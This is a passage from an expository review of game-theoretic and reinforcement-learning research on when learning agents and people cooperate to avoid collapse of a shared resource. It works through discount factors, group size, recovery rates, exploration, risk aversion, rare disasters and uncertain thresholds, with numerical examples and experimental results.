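The top row matches the pattern the 2020 paper reports for a severe collapse. As agents give more weight to the future, the game changes from a tragedy of the commons, in which carelessness is always the better choice, to a coordination problem with two stable outcomes. At still higher discount factors it becomes what the paper calls a comedy of the commons, in which care is the better choice whatever the others do. The other rows illustrate the paper's point that strong concern for the future sometimes isn't enough. If a collapse is mild, carelessness remains stable even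 among very patient agents, and if recovery is also quick, care is never stable. According to the paper, concern for the future brings about these shifts in the game only if the collapse is also distant in time, presumably because an imminent collapse would affect short-sighted agents too.

*Collective cooperative intelligence* quantifies the same pattern by running the averaged learning equations from 250 random starting behaviours at each discount factor. During a collapse, each agent loses 5 per period and the chance of recovery is 1% per period. Each careless agent adds 10 percentage points to the risk of collapse. The agents always ended up careless at discount factors below 0.7 and always careful above 0.85. In between, the result depended on their starting behaviour.

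The agents' history mattered as well. When Barfuss, Flack and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during learning, careless agents became careful at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, the agents stayed careful until it reached 0.7. A temporary change in incentives can therefore have a lasting effect, good or bad. Near the boundary between the two outcomes, it also takes time to tell which way a group is going. Two almost identical groups appeared to have settled for over 200 learning steps before one became careful and the other careless.

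### Why larger groups lose the incentive

Geng and colleagues model groups with a public goods game. Each careful member contributes *c* to a pool, which is multiplied by $r_A$ in the prosperous state or by a smaller $r_B$ in the degraded state, then divided equally among all *k* members, careful or not. As before, each careless member adds 1/*k* to the chance of degradation, and the state recovers after one period in which every member is careful.

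Suppose care costs 1, $r_A$ is 3, $r_B$ is 1 and γ is 0.9. If everyone is careful, each member earns 2 in the prosperous state and 0 in the degraded one. In a group of four, a member that is careless once saves 1, but the pool shrinks by 3 and the member's share of that loss is 0.75, so its net gain is 0.25. The careless act also creates a one in four chance of losing 2 in the next period, an expected discounted loss of 0.9 × 2/4 = 0.45. The loss is greater than the gain, so care is stable.

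In a group of five, the gain rises to 0.40 because the member bears less of the damage to the pool. The expected later loss falls to 0.36 because the chance of degradation is now only one in five. Care is no longer stable. The gap widens as the group grows:

| Group size | Gain now from one careless act | Expected later loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
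| 50 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

With letters in place of numbers, the gain is *c*(1 − $r_A$/*k*) and the later loss is γ*c*($r_A$ − $r_B$)/*k*. Multiplying both by *k*/*c* and rearranging gives the limit on group size:

$$r_A + \gamma\,(r_A - r_B) > k$$

Here it is 3 + 1.8, or 4.8.

Care must also be the better choice for each member when the system is already degraded. In that state, a single careless member is certain to block recovery, so it loses the full γ*c*($r_A$ − $r_B$) instead of one *k*th of it. It always gains less than *c* by being careless. Care is therefore the better choice in the degraded state for groups of any size if γ($r_A$ − $r_B$) is at least 1, and in the example it is 1.8.

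In a group of five, if everyone else is always careful, each member has good reason to help repair the system but not to look after it once it is repaired. The group still can't settle into a routine of repairing the system and then neglecting it, because if everyone is careless in the prosperous state, the system degrades again at once and repairing it isn't worthwhile.

More patience does not help the group of five, because the limit of 3 + 2γ stays below 5 for every discount factor below 1. Groups of three or fewer don't need the changing environment at all, because each member's share of the tripled pool already covers what it contributes by taking care. In this example, then, the threat of degradation adds only groups of four to those in which care is stable. When recovery takes one period, the limit stays below 2$r_A$ − $r_B$ whatever the payoffs. Geng and colleagues' simulations of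 105 agents roughly agree with the formula. With $r_A$ = 2.8, $r_B$ = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the formula gives a limit of 4.4, and care emerged in groups of three and became less common as group size increased.

The limit comes largely from the assumption that each member's share of the danger shrinks as the group grows. If one careless act instead had a 60% chance of degrading the system, however many members there were, the expected later loss would be 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. This is more than the 1 that carelessness could save, so care would be stable in a group of any size. Members of a large group therefore have a stronger incentive to be careful when any one of them can wreck the system than when each adds only a little risk. The incentive is weaker still for the thousand chips sharing a power supply. Because the breaker tolerates a few sprints, one chip adds no danger by sprinting while all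 the others hold back, so no discount factor can make it stable for every chip to hold back all the time.

When each agent causes a smaller share of the danger, care can still be stable if a collapse is severe enough, but the required loss grows with the group. Suppose that in the invented collapse game γ is 0.9, *p* is 0.1 and the same total of 20 percentage points of danger is divided among more agents. For care to be stable, each agent must then lose at least 0.1 per period in a collapse if there are two agents, 8.6 if there are ten and 104 if there are a hundred. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. In large groups, the critical severity of a collapse divided by the number of actors approaches a fixed value that does not depend on how productive cooperation is. This may be because the gains from cooperation are small compared with the required loss. When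 that loss is 104, as in the invented game, it hardly matters whether joint care earns each agent 2 or 3.

### How recovery changes the limit

So far, a fully careful group has repaired the system in a single period. Geng and colleagues also derive a formula in which recovery succeeds only with probability ρ in each period when everyone is careful. The limit on group size becomes

$$k < r_A + \frac{\gamma\,(r_A - r_B)}{1-\gamma+\gamma\rho}$$

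provided that care still pays in the degraded state. With the same payoffs as before, slower recovery at first makes care stable in larger groups:

| Chance of recovery per period | Largest group in which care in both states is stable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.05 | no group of four or more |

Slow recovery makes degradation more harmful, so members have more reason to avoid it. When the chance of recovery is 0.1, each member loses 10.5 over time from degradation instead of 2. But slow recovery also makes repair less worthwhile. When the chance is 0.05, a member of a degraded group of four who acts carefully loses a net 0.75 now for an expected later benefit of only 0.62, so members give up on repair.

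They may still be careful while the system is prosperous. If everyone is careful until the system degrades and careless afterwards, degradation is permanent and each member loses everything it would have earned later. With the example's payoffs, this rule is stable in groups of up to 20 members, and the limit rises without bound as γ approaches 1. Geng and colleagues conclude that the environment can keep a group of any size careful in this way. But the first accident ends this care for good. If each member slips in 5% of its choices, the chance of degradation also averages 5% per period, and the prosperous state lasts only about 20 periods.

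The group could still physically repair the system, but no member has a reason to start. The economists Wagener and de Zeeuw reach a similar conclusion in their work on games with tipping points, including a model of a lake. They find that partial cooperation can restore a damaged system, but that this is harder than preventing the damage, so a physically reversible system may be "socially irreversible".

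If the degraded state is permanent, the disaster happens only once, and agents cannot learn from it by trial and error. The mathematics of learning then no longer applies, because its averages assume that agents visit every state repeatedly. The 2019 paper by Barfuss and colleagues explicitly excludes states that the system can never leave.

### Seeing the damage, and other assumptions

All these conditions assume that every agent knows which state the system is in. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* points out that earlier research on games with changing environments made this assumption implicitly. The assumption matters a great deal for agents that learn only from experience.

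Suppose the agents in the two-agent game cannot tell the two states apart and remember nothing. After a careless act, an agent earns 5 and then has a poor period. It cannot connect the two, because the situation looks the same as before. Instead, it attributes the low reward to whatever it does in the poor period, which is usually the careful act. In Geng and colleagues' equations, the expected future is then the same after either act, so carelessness looks better by exactly *c* at every discount factor, however much the agent cares about the future. Remembering what both agents did in the last period would solve the problem in this game, because those acts determine the current state.

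Sawicki and colleagues, however, describe a model in which partial uncertainty about the state pushed agents towards cooperation, but only when all of them were equally uncertain. Better monitoring therefore won't necessarily help at every step, particularly if only some agents get it.

The assumption of two states is less restrictive. The stability test works for any finite number of states, although the formulas are longer. But a two-state model can leave out the delay between a careless act and its consequences. If the poor period in the two-agent game came five periods after the careless act instead of one, the agent would discount the loss five times. Care would then require 3γ⁵ > 1, which raises the minimum discount factor from 0.33 to 0.80. Agents therefore have to be much more patient to act carefully in systems that decline through several harmless-looking stages.

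The formulas also assume identical agents. In the group of four, care is stable if every member has a discount factor above 0.5. A member that ignores the future completely gains 0.25 from each careless act in the prosperous state and 0.75 in the degraded state, so it never learns to be careful. If such a member replaces one of the four, the system degrades after four periods on average, even if the other three are always careful. The system then never recovers, because recovery requires all four to be careful.

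Differences in belief can do similar damage. An agent that expects a mild collapse has less reason to be careful than an equally patient agent that expects a severe one. The 2020 paper by Barfuss and colleagues suggests that polarised beliefs about climate change could threaten global agreements for this reason. *Collective cooperative intelligence* lists as an open problem in the field how care can arise in large groups of learners that differ from one another.

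## Whether learners reach the careful outcome

In many of the games described so far, care and carelessness are both stable outcomes. Which one a group of learners reaches depends on how they start, how they learn, and chance.

### Thresholds and basins

The stag hunt gets its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag stands for the careful act. Let $r_c$ be each hunter's payoff when both hunt the stag, $r_h$ the payoff from a hare, and $r_s$ the payoff from hunting the stag alone, with $r_c > r_h > r_s$. If the partner is careful with probability *p*, care is worth $p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_s$ on average. This equals $r_h$ when *p* is

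$$p^* = \frac{r_h - r_s}{r_c - r_s}$$

With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, care averages more than carelessness only if the partner is careful more than 70% of the time. An agent whose partner is careful 60% of the time averages 1 from care and 2 from carelessness, so it learns to be careless, which makes care less worthwhile for its partner.

Care is risk-dominant if *p*\* is below one half, which makes it the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to be careful or careless. In this example carelessness is risk-dominant, although mutual care has more than twice the payoff of mutual carelessness. In the two-airline game, care is risk-dominant when protection costs 185 (*p*\* = 25%) but not when it costs 195 (*p*\* = 75%).

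If both agents start above the threshold, they end up careful, and if both start below it, they end up careless. If they start on opposite sides, the lower one becomes more careful because its partner is careful enough, while the higher one becomes less careful, and the outcome depends on which crosses the threshold first. For two learners that follow the replicator equation from the previous section, with all pairs of starting probabilities weighted equally, half of the starting points lead to the careful outcome at a threshold of 0.5, about 35% at 0.6 and about 22% at 0.7.

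Other learning rules give different basins for the same payoffs. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.6 in which changing the learning rule moved the boundary between the basins to about 0.43. Most starting points then led to the stag, although hunting hares was still risk-dominant because risk dominance depends only on the payoffs. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) reports another stag hunt, in which ordinary learners that adjusted in whichever direction raised their own payoff reached the stag from 36 of 81 starting points.

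Whether agents learn to cooperate also depends on how quickly they adjust their estimates. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents can learn "grim trigger", which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting from then on. For a middle range of discount factors, between one sixteenth and three quarters of starting points lead to this outcome. Patient agents that explore little can reach cooperation from more starting points if they adjust their estimates gradually than if they adjust them fully at each step.

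Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested how well basins predict behaviour. He simulated pairs of Q-learners under 150,000 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. All of these had a cooperative equilibrium, but defection still dominated in a large part of the range. Cooperation appeared when the cooperative basin's pull, measured by both its depth and width, was strong enough relative to that of the other basin. Across 24 laboratory versions of the game, the learners' cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 with those of people. Schaefer fitted part of his formula to the simulations and did not prove it, but the results are good evidence that the existence of a careful equilibrium does not reliably predict whether learners will reach it.

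### How exploration loosens a careless habit

Geng and colleagues study exploration in a game where, while the system is prosperous, a careful act lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 5. Any careless act degrades the system. Both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each period whatever they do. The discount factor is 0.9.

These agents explore because their learning rule adds a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable. A number η sets the size of the bonus. Let *z* be the logarithm of the odds that an agent is careful, so that *z* is 0 when it is careful half the time and about −4.6 when it is careful 1% of the time. Geng and colleagues show that, in suitable units of time,

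$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \eta z$$

where *D* is how much more care is worth than carelessness, given how both agents currently behave.

Without exploration, *z* adds up every past advantage. When both agents are careless, carelessness is worth about 1 more than care, so *z* keeps falling while they stay careless. The longer they have been careless, the longer the habit takes to undo, even if the incentives change.

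Exploration pulls *z* back towards zero, and the pull is stronger for more extreme habits. If η is 0.5 and both agents are careful 1% of the time, the advantage of carelessness pushes *z* down at a rate of 1, but exploration pulls it up at a rate of 2.3, so the agents become more careful until the two effects balance at about 13%. If η is 1.5, they would reach about 34% even if the advantage of carelessness stayed at 1. But that advantage shrinks as they become more careful, because the prosperous state lasts longer and is worth more to protect. At about 48% the advantage disappears, and above that the incentives favour care.

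Solving the equation for identical agents gives the following resting points:

| Exploration strength η | Share of careful choices at which learning can settle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13%, or almost 100% |
| 1.5 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 52%, or almost 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

Geng and colleagues mapped which starting points lead to the careful outcome at the same four exploration settings, including starting points at which the two agents differ. At 0.5, about half of the starting points led there. At 1.5, every starting point did, provided both agents had some chance of taking either act. The agents were less careful at the two highest settings, because strong exploration pulls good habits as well as bad ones back towards an even split between the two acts.

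Nearly full care is the only resting point of the same equation when η is between about 0.9 and 2. Multiplying every payoff by ten would multiply both ends of this range by ten, so a designer who doesn't know the stakes can't be sure of choosing a helpful value of η.

The outcome also depends on how the agents explore. In this model, agents very rarely act carelessly once care is worth much more than carelessness, as it is when both are almost always careful. Agents that pick at random one time in ten would keep doing so however much more care was worth. Even if both favoured care, each would be careless in 5% of its choices, and together they would degrade the system in nearly 10% of prosperous periods. With a 5% chance of recovery per period, the system would be prosperous only about a third of the time.

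### Escaping by luck

Learners can also leave a basin because their samples are misleading. A Q-learner that updates from a batch of *B* interactions averages their results, so the random error in its estimates is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues started Q-learners in the careless equilibrium of a stag hunt. Learners with small batches soon switched to acting carefully, but those with large batches stayed careless.

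Each player in this game earned *R* = 4 if both were careful and *P* = 1 if both were careless. If only one was careful, that player earned *S* = 0 and the careless one earned *T* = 2. A careless player that tries care usually earns 0, so it estimates that care is worse. Occasionally its partner tries care at the same moment and both earn 4. In a small batch, one such event can raise the estimate for care enough to change the player's behaviour. A careful player is less likely to switch to carelessness in this way, because a careless act never earns more than 2 and the player usually earns 4.

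Geng and colleagues derive approximate rates of switching for rare exploration, where α is the learning rate:

$$\text{leaving carelessness: } e^{-\frac{B}{\alpha}\left(\frac{P-S}{R-S}\right)^2} \qquad \text{leaving care: } e^{-\frac{B}{\alpha}\left(\frac{R-T}{T-P}\right)^2}$$

The squared terms are 1/16 for leaving the careless outcome and 4 for leaving the careful one, so learners stay careful far longer than they stay careless. Larger batches make both switches exponentially rarer. Small batches make it easier for learners to become careful but also easier for them to become careless again, so whether small batches help overall depends on the payoffs.

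Geng and colleagues conclude that the learners spend more time being careful if care is risk-dominant, but their formulas imply that this can happen even when care is not risk-dominant. In the two-chip game with the sensitive breaker, for example, the threshold is exactly one half, so neither act is risk-dominant. The squared terms still favour care, at 1/25 for leaving carelessness and 1/9 for leaving care.

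These formulas describe self-play, in which one set of estimates controls both players, so they change their behaviour together. Independent learners would find it harder to reach the careful outcome, because an agent that starts acting carefully will not continue unless its partner soon does the same.

### Care that rests on too little exploration

The false cooperation that Geng and colleagues found in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a precise limit. If care costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, and each learner picks at random with probability ε, the false cooperation can last only if

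$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{c/b}$$

While care looks better, both learners seldom try carelessness, so their estimate of its value rises slowly. When that estimate overtakes the one for care, both become careless at once and their payoffs drop. They now act carelessly almost every time, so their estimate for carelessness falls quickly. Their estimate for care barely changes in the meantime, so care looks better again.

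With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the limit is 0.29. At ε = 0.01, care looks better about 99.5% of the time, and in a simulation this would be hard to tell from a real careful equilibrium. With *b* = 5, the limit rises to 0.55, so exploration rates of a few percent are far too low to rule out this error. The calculation assumes that both learners have identical estimates and switch at the same moment. This would be only roughly true of separately trained agents.

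Raising the exploration rate is a useful check because false cooperation disappears above the limit. In the changing environment, by contrast, a moderate increase in exploration made the careful outcome easier to reach. Exploration can only help agents discover an existing advantage to acting carefully.

### Noisy partners

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) attributes much of the loss of coordination in a crowded navigation task to agents disturbing one another's learning. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disturbance can also destroy care that agents have already learned. If a partner is accidentally careless while exploring, the learner treats this as evidence that care isn't rewarded and becomes less careful. The paper claims that a learner just above the threshold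 eventually falls below it and cannot recover.

Their formula does not support the claim. If a learner starts a small margin *m* above the threshold and its partner explores at rate δ, they give its probability of being careful as

$$p(t) \approx p^* + m\,e^{-\lambda\delta t}$$

with λ a positive constant. The last term shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. A learner that starts at 0.75 approaches a threshold of 0.70 without crossing it. Random variation could push it across once the margin is thin, but the formula leaves that variation out.

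Noise in a partner's choices is a serious danger near the boundary of the careful basin but a minor one well inside it. Suppose a partner would be careful 75% of the time but picks at random in 20% of its choices. It is then careful 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, which is exactly the threshold, so any more noise makes carelessness the better reply. A partner that would otherwise always be careful reaches the threshold only when it picks at random 60% of the time.

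The experiments are mixed as well. In one, a standard learner that cared only about its average payoff settled on hunting the stag about 63% of the time. In another, similar learners did so more than 90% of the time, even with 40% partner noise. In the main tests, the partner's behaviour varied at random instead of responding to what it learned, so they show how a learner copes with an erratic partner but not whether two learners undermine each other.

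Ganguly and colleagues propose shrinking the updates that follow careful acts when the partner is unpredictable. In their tests with a noisy partner, this kept the learner careful more than 92% of the time. They argue that the method works by lowering the threshold at which care becomes the better act, but this is doubtful. Each update depends on how far the reward differs from the agent's recent average. If that average is up to date, smaller updates change how fast the agent learns but not the threshold.

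### When risk aversion hurts and when it helps

Ganguly and colleagues argue that risk aversion makes an agent less likely to take care if the agent values each act at its average payoff minus a penalty for variability. The penalty is β times the payoff's standard deviation, where a larger β means stronger risk aversion.

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, suppose the partner is careful 80% of the time. Care earns 3 on average with a standard deviation of 4, and carelessness earns a certain 2. An agent with β = 0 chooses care. With β = 0.5, it values care at only 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and chooses carelessness. The new threshold is the value of *q* that solves

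$$q - \beta\sqrt{q(1-q)} = p^*$$

which gives 0.87 instead of 0.70. Ganguly and colleagues divide the increase by the difference between the best and worst payoffs, and so get about 0.72. That division does not follow from their own condition, so they have the direction right but greatly understate the effect.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, report the same tendency in a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. Two agents collected resources, with hares close to where they started and stags in the corners. When they met, each earned 4 if both carried a stag and 2 if both carried a hare. If they carried different animals, the agent with the hare earned 2 and the other earned nothing. The more risk-averse pairs settled on hares, with a team return of about 20 per episode, while the less risk-averse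 pairs settled on stags, with a return of about 60.

The hare hunters kept a larger share of their return when the researchers made a partner act erratically. But that measure compares each team only with its own earlier return, and a team that fell from 60 to 30 would still earn more than one that stayed at 20. The evidence is also limited because each setting had a single training run and the algorithm used every player's value estimates, which independent learners would not have.

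Carelessness is the riskier choice around many shared risks, including the sensitive breaker, though it is the safer choice in both stag hunts. If chip B holds back half the time, chip A earns 3.5 on average whether it sprints or holds back. The breaker trips 25% of the time if A holds back and 65% of the time if A sprints. Since a trip lowers A's payoff by 10, the standard deviation is 4.3 for holding back and 4.8 for sprinting. A risk-averse chip therefore prefers to hold back, and with β = 0.5 the threshold for holding back falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

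If the payoffs in the table were fixed payments instead of averages over trips, B's choice would be the only source of risk. Holding back would then earn 6 or 1 and sprinting 5 or 2, so holding back would have the more variable payoff. With β = 0.5, the threshold would rise to 0.72. Whether risk aversion helps therefore depends on what makes the payoffs vary, which a table of averages does not show.

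*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves a related result for symmetric games with two actions. If one equilibrium has the higher payoff and its action is also safer when agents choose differently, agents settle on it in the long run whatever their attitude to risk. If one equilibrium has the higher payoff but the other is safer, sufficiently risk-averse agents end up at the safer one.

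Risk aversion is less useful for changing the behaviour of chips that are already careless. When B holds back less than 37.5% of the time, A's payoff varies more if A holds back than if it sprints, because sprinting makes a trip so likely that the result is fairly predictable. Risk aversion then favours sprinting. It also has no effect on a learner that has never experienced a trip, because that learner has no losses to estimate the risk from.

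## Learning about disasters that are rare or whose threshold is unknown

The rarer disasters are, the more likely a learner is to have experienced no losses. Suppose carelessness saves an agent 1 per round but brings a loss of 2,000 with probability 0.001. The expected loss is 2 per round, so care is better by 1 per round on average. But the chance of getting through 500 careless rounds without a disaster is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Most agents would by then have received 500 rewards of 1 and have no reason to stop. Even after 3,000 careless rounds, about 5% of agents would have seen no disaster.

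The other agents overestimate the danger. An agent that sees one disaster in 500 rounds estimates the average loss from carelessness at 3 per round, when the true figure is 1. After 500 rounds, no agent's own average is close to 1.

A further problem is that Q-learners gradually forget disasters. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 values care at 0 and carelessness at 1, and its actions in one round don't affect the payoffs in later rounds. A disaster lowers its estimate for carelessness from 1 to −199, so it becomes careful except when it explores. Each safe careless act then moves the estimate a tenth of the way back towards 1, and after 51 of them carelessness looks better again. If the agent picks an action at random one time in ten, this takes about 1,000 rounds. The next disaster comes, on average, after another 1,000 or so careless rounds. The agent therefore spends roughly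 half its time being careless, however long it learns. With a learning rate of 0.001, it would take about 690 safe careless acts instead of 51, but the agent would also learn everything else much more slowly.

### One system, one history

A system that fails with probability 0.001 per round while its agents are careless has a 61% chance of getting through 500 careless rounds without a disaster. If a hundred agents each had their own such system, about 39 of them would have seen a disaster by then and could warn the rest. If all hundred share one system, there is a 61% chance that none of them has seen a disaster. Their agreement that carelessness is safe would then be no evidence that they are right, because they all learned from the same lucky run.

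Some agents can learn the wrong lesson from the disaster, because everyone bears the loss, including the few that happened to be trying care in that round. With a learning rate of 0.1, those few lower their estimate for care to −200 while their estimate for carelessness stays at 1, so they go on being careless. The agents that had been careless become careful. If a second disaster followed soon afterwards, most agents would be careful when it happened, so they would lower their estimate for care to −200 as well and go back to being careless.

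### What people learn from small samples

People misjudge rare losses too, even when the losses are far more common than one in a thousand. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students a set of choices between two options. Half read the odds. The others sampled outcomes by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked before choosing for real money. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, and the gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

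The students who sampled usually stopped after only about 15 draws across both options. In this problem, 12 of the 25 saw the large loss less often than the odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Six of the other 13 took it. Recent draws also counted for more. Across all problems, the later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the earlier half predicted 59%.

Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that small samples explain the whole effect, but Barron and Ursino (2013) argue against this in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. The dispute matters less for software learners, because a lucky sample alone misleads 61% of them in the rare-disaster example, and a fixed learning rate gives recent outcomes more weight by design.

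A bad outcome can make a learner underestimate an option and avoid it, so the learner never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Overestimates don't last in the same way, because the learner keeps choosing the option and finds out its mistake. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to learners that choose the worse-looking option less often instead of dropping it, which means that exploration weakens the bias but does not remove it.

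The hot stove effect can encourage or discourage care around a shared risk. An agent that has suffered a disaster tends to stay careful, which helps if carelessness really is worse. But in a stag hunt, an agent whose first attempt at care failed may not try again, even after its partner has changed. An agent that underestimates a rare danger can correct its mistake only by suffering the disaster.

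### Testing how much a system can bear

Some disasters happen only when total use passes a threshold. If the threshold is fixed but unknown, agents can stay forever at a level that has proved safe, and the danger comes from trying a higher one. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) analyses this problem with the example of a freshwater reservoir that refills every year. If its users together draw too much, saltwater gets in and ruins it for good. They know that their present use is safe, but not how much more they can safely draw.

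When the users test a higher level by drawing more water, they either ruin the reservoir or learn that the level is safe. If it is safe, they still don't learn how close they came to the threshold. Diekert shows that they should therefore test once or never. Going from 30 units to 50 carries the same total risk in one step as in ten, but one step brings the extra water sooner. If a test is not worthwhile this year, it won't be next year either, because nobody will have learned anything new. The users should also test a smaller increase when the known safe level is higher, because they have less to gain and more to lose.

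The threat of ruin can thus hold agents back without enforcement. If the safe level is valuable enough, there is an equilibrium in which nobody draws more than that. If it is less valuable, there is usually an equilibrium in which agents test a higher level once and stay there if the reservoir survives. Diekert calls these equilibria cautious. There is always an aggressive equilibrium too, in which everyone takes as much as possible at once, because no agent can save the reservoir alone.

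Even the cautious equilibrium can be very risky. In Diekert's example, satisfaction grows with the square root of the water used, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to the reservoir's full yield. The table applies his formulas to a yield of 100 units, 30 of which the agents know are safe, with a discount factor of 0.8.

| Agents | Joint increase in use | Chance of ruining the reservoir | Safe level at which nobody would test |
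|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13% | 38 |
| 2 | 15 | 21% | 43 |
| 5 | 33 | 46% | 53 |
| 10 | 62 | 88% | 64 |

Each agent gets all of its own extra water but bears only part of the loss, so larger groups take bigger risks. Diekert chose such a low discount factor to magnify the effect. At a discount factor of 0.95, ten agents would increase their use by 16 units, with a 22% chance of ruin, while a single owner would increase it by 5 units, with a 7% chance.

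The rule of testing at most once still holds when there is a delay between crossing the threshold and seeing the damage, although the delay lowers the expected loss from testing. The rule can fail if going further past the threshold does more harm, because a single owner may then test in several small steps. The two agents in Diekert's example still made one large test unless their discount factor was at least 0.998.

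Independent learners would keep testing rather than stop after one test, because they keep exploring. Suppose a hundred agents have learned to be careful, but each is still careless at random in 5% of rounds. Usually about five are careless at once, but in about four rounds out of every thousand, twelve or more are. The group therefore tests higher levels of carelessness without any agent deciding to.

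### Cautious, dangerous and dreadful equilibria

Diekert's example spreads the possible thresholds evenly. When experts disagree, beliefs may instead cluster around two values. *Collective Risk-Taking in the Commons* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2019) studies a game with two possible thresholds. In the experiment, three people each claim part of a resource that holds either 18 or 24 units. If their claims add up to more than it turns out to hold, all three get nothing.

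In a cautious equilibrium, the claims add up to 18, which is safe. In a dangerous equilibrium, they add up to 24, and everyone gets nothing if the resource holds only 18. In a dreadful equilibrium, any two claims together exceed 24, so no agent can prevent the collapse by claiming less on its own.

Let *p* be the probability that the resource holds 24 units. If the other two claim 6 each, the third can have 6 for certain or 12 with probability *p*. A person who cares only about the average amount they get should claim 6 when *p* is at most 0.5. If the others claim 8 each, the choice is between 2 for certain and 8 with probability *p*, so claiming 8 is better when *p* is at least 0.25. When *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5, everyone claiming 6 and everyone claiming 8 are both equilibria, although everyone would do better in the cautious one. The problem remains for risk-averse people whose satisfaction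 grows with the square root of what they get, but for them both equilibria exist when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.71.

Restraint can easily break down when there are two separate thresholds, because total claims of 19 are as dangerous as total claims of 24. Once the others have pushed the total past 18, a person who claims a little less gives up units without making anyone safer.

Bochet and colleagues tested the game on 216 people in Bern and Abu Dhabi, who played ten rounds with changing partners and knew the odds.

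| Probability that the resource holds 24 | Claims added up to 18 | Claims added up to 24 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 5% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 12% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 58% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 79% | 21% |

Claiming 8 was reasonable at the highest probabilities. At 0.9, it yields 7.2 on average if everyone does it, compared with a guaranteed 6. The groups had the most trouble at 0.7, where everyone claiming 8 yields 5.6 on average and neither choice is clearly better. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict which equilibrium they aimed for. Bochet and colleagues note that ten rounds may have been too few for people to settle on an equilibrium.

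### Uncertainty about the threshold and about the damage

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg report that groups are almost certain to avoid a known threshold because they fear crossing it. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain, but uncertainty about how much damage would follow made no difference.

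Barrett and Dannenberg's next experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), shows how little uncertainty is needed. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips, but a group could buy only 100 at the lower price.

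A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95. If the threshold is known and the group has just enough chips, holding one back costs the student €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 20 and the others are aiming for the top, holding one back raises the chance of disaster by a twentieth, an expected loss of €0.75. The expected loss equals the saving when the range is 15.8.

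| Threshold | Expected loss from holding back one chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who honoured their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | none | 18% |

The same calculation explains why uncertainty about the size of the loss has so little effect. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, withholding a chip needed to reach a known threshold still costs €15 on average. An uncertain threshold spreads that expected loss over many chips, so withholding any one of them seems to make little difference.

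Real learners may be worse off than these students, who at least knew the range. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which groups did particularly badly when they did not know the odds of different thresholds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) summarises earlier experiments in which the less sure people were of a resource's size, the more they tended to overestimate it and take too much.

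Diekert argues that the sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds disappears when agents interact over time. This is compatible with Barrett and Dannenberg's result, because Diekert's agents start at a level they know is safe and can stay there, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students started on the wrong side of the threshold and had to pay to reach safety. Uncertainty should therefore do less harm in a system that is already running safely than in one that the agents first have to make safe.

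### Paying to learn the risk

In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, agents know how many contributors a group needs, but not how likely disaster is if it has too few. That probability is a new random number between 0 and 1 in each game. Some agents always contribute and some never do. Adaptive agents pay a fee to learn the probability, and contribute if it is at least as high as a fixed tolerance. All agents tend to copy those that earn more.

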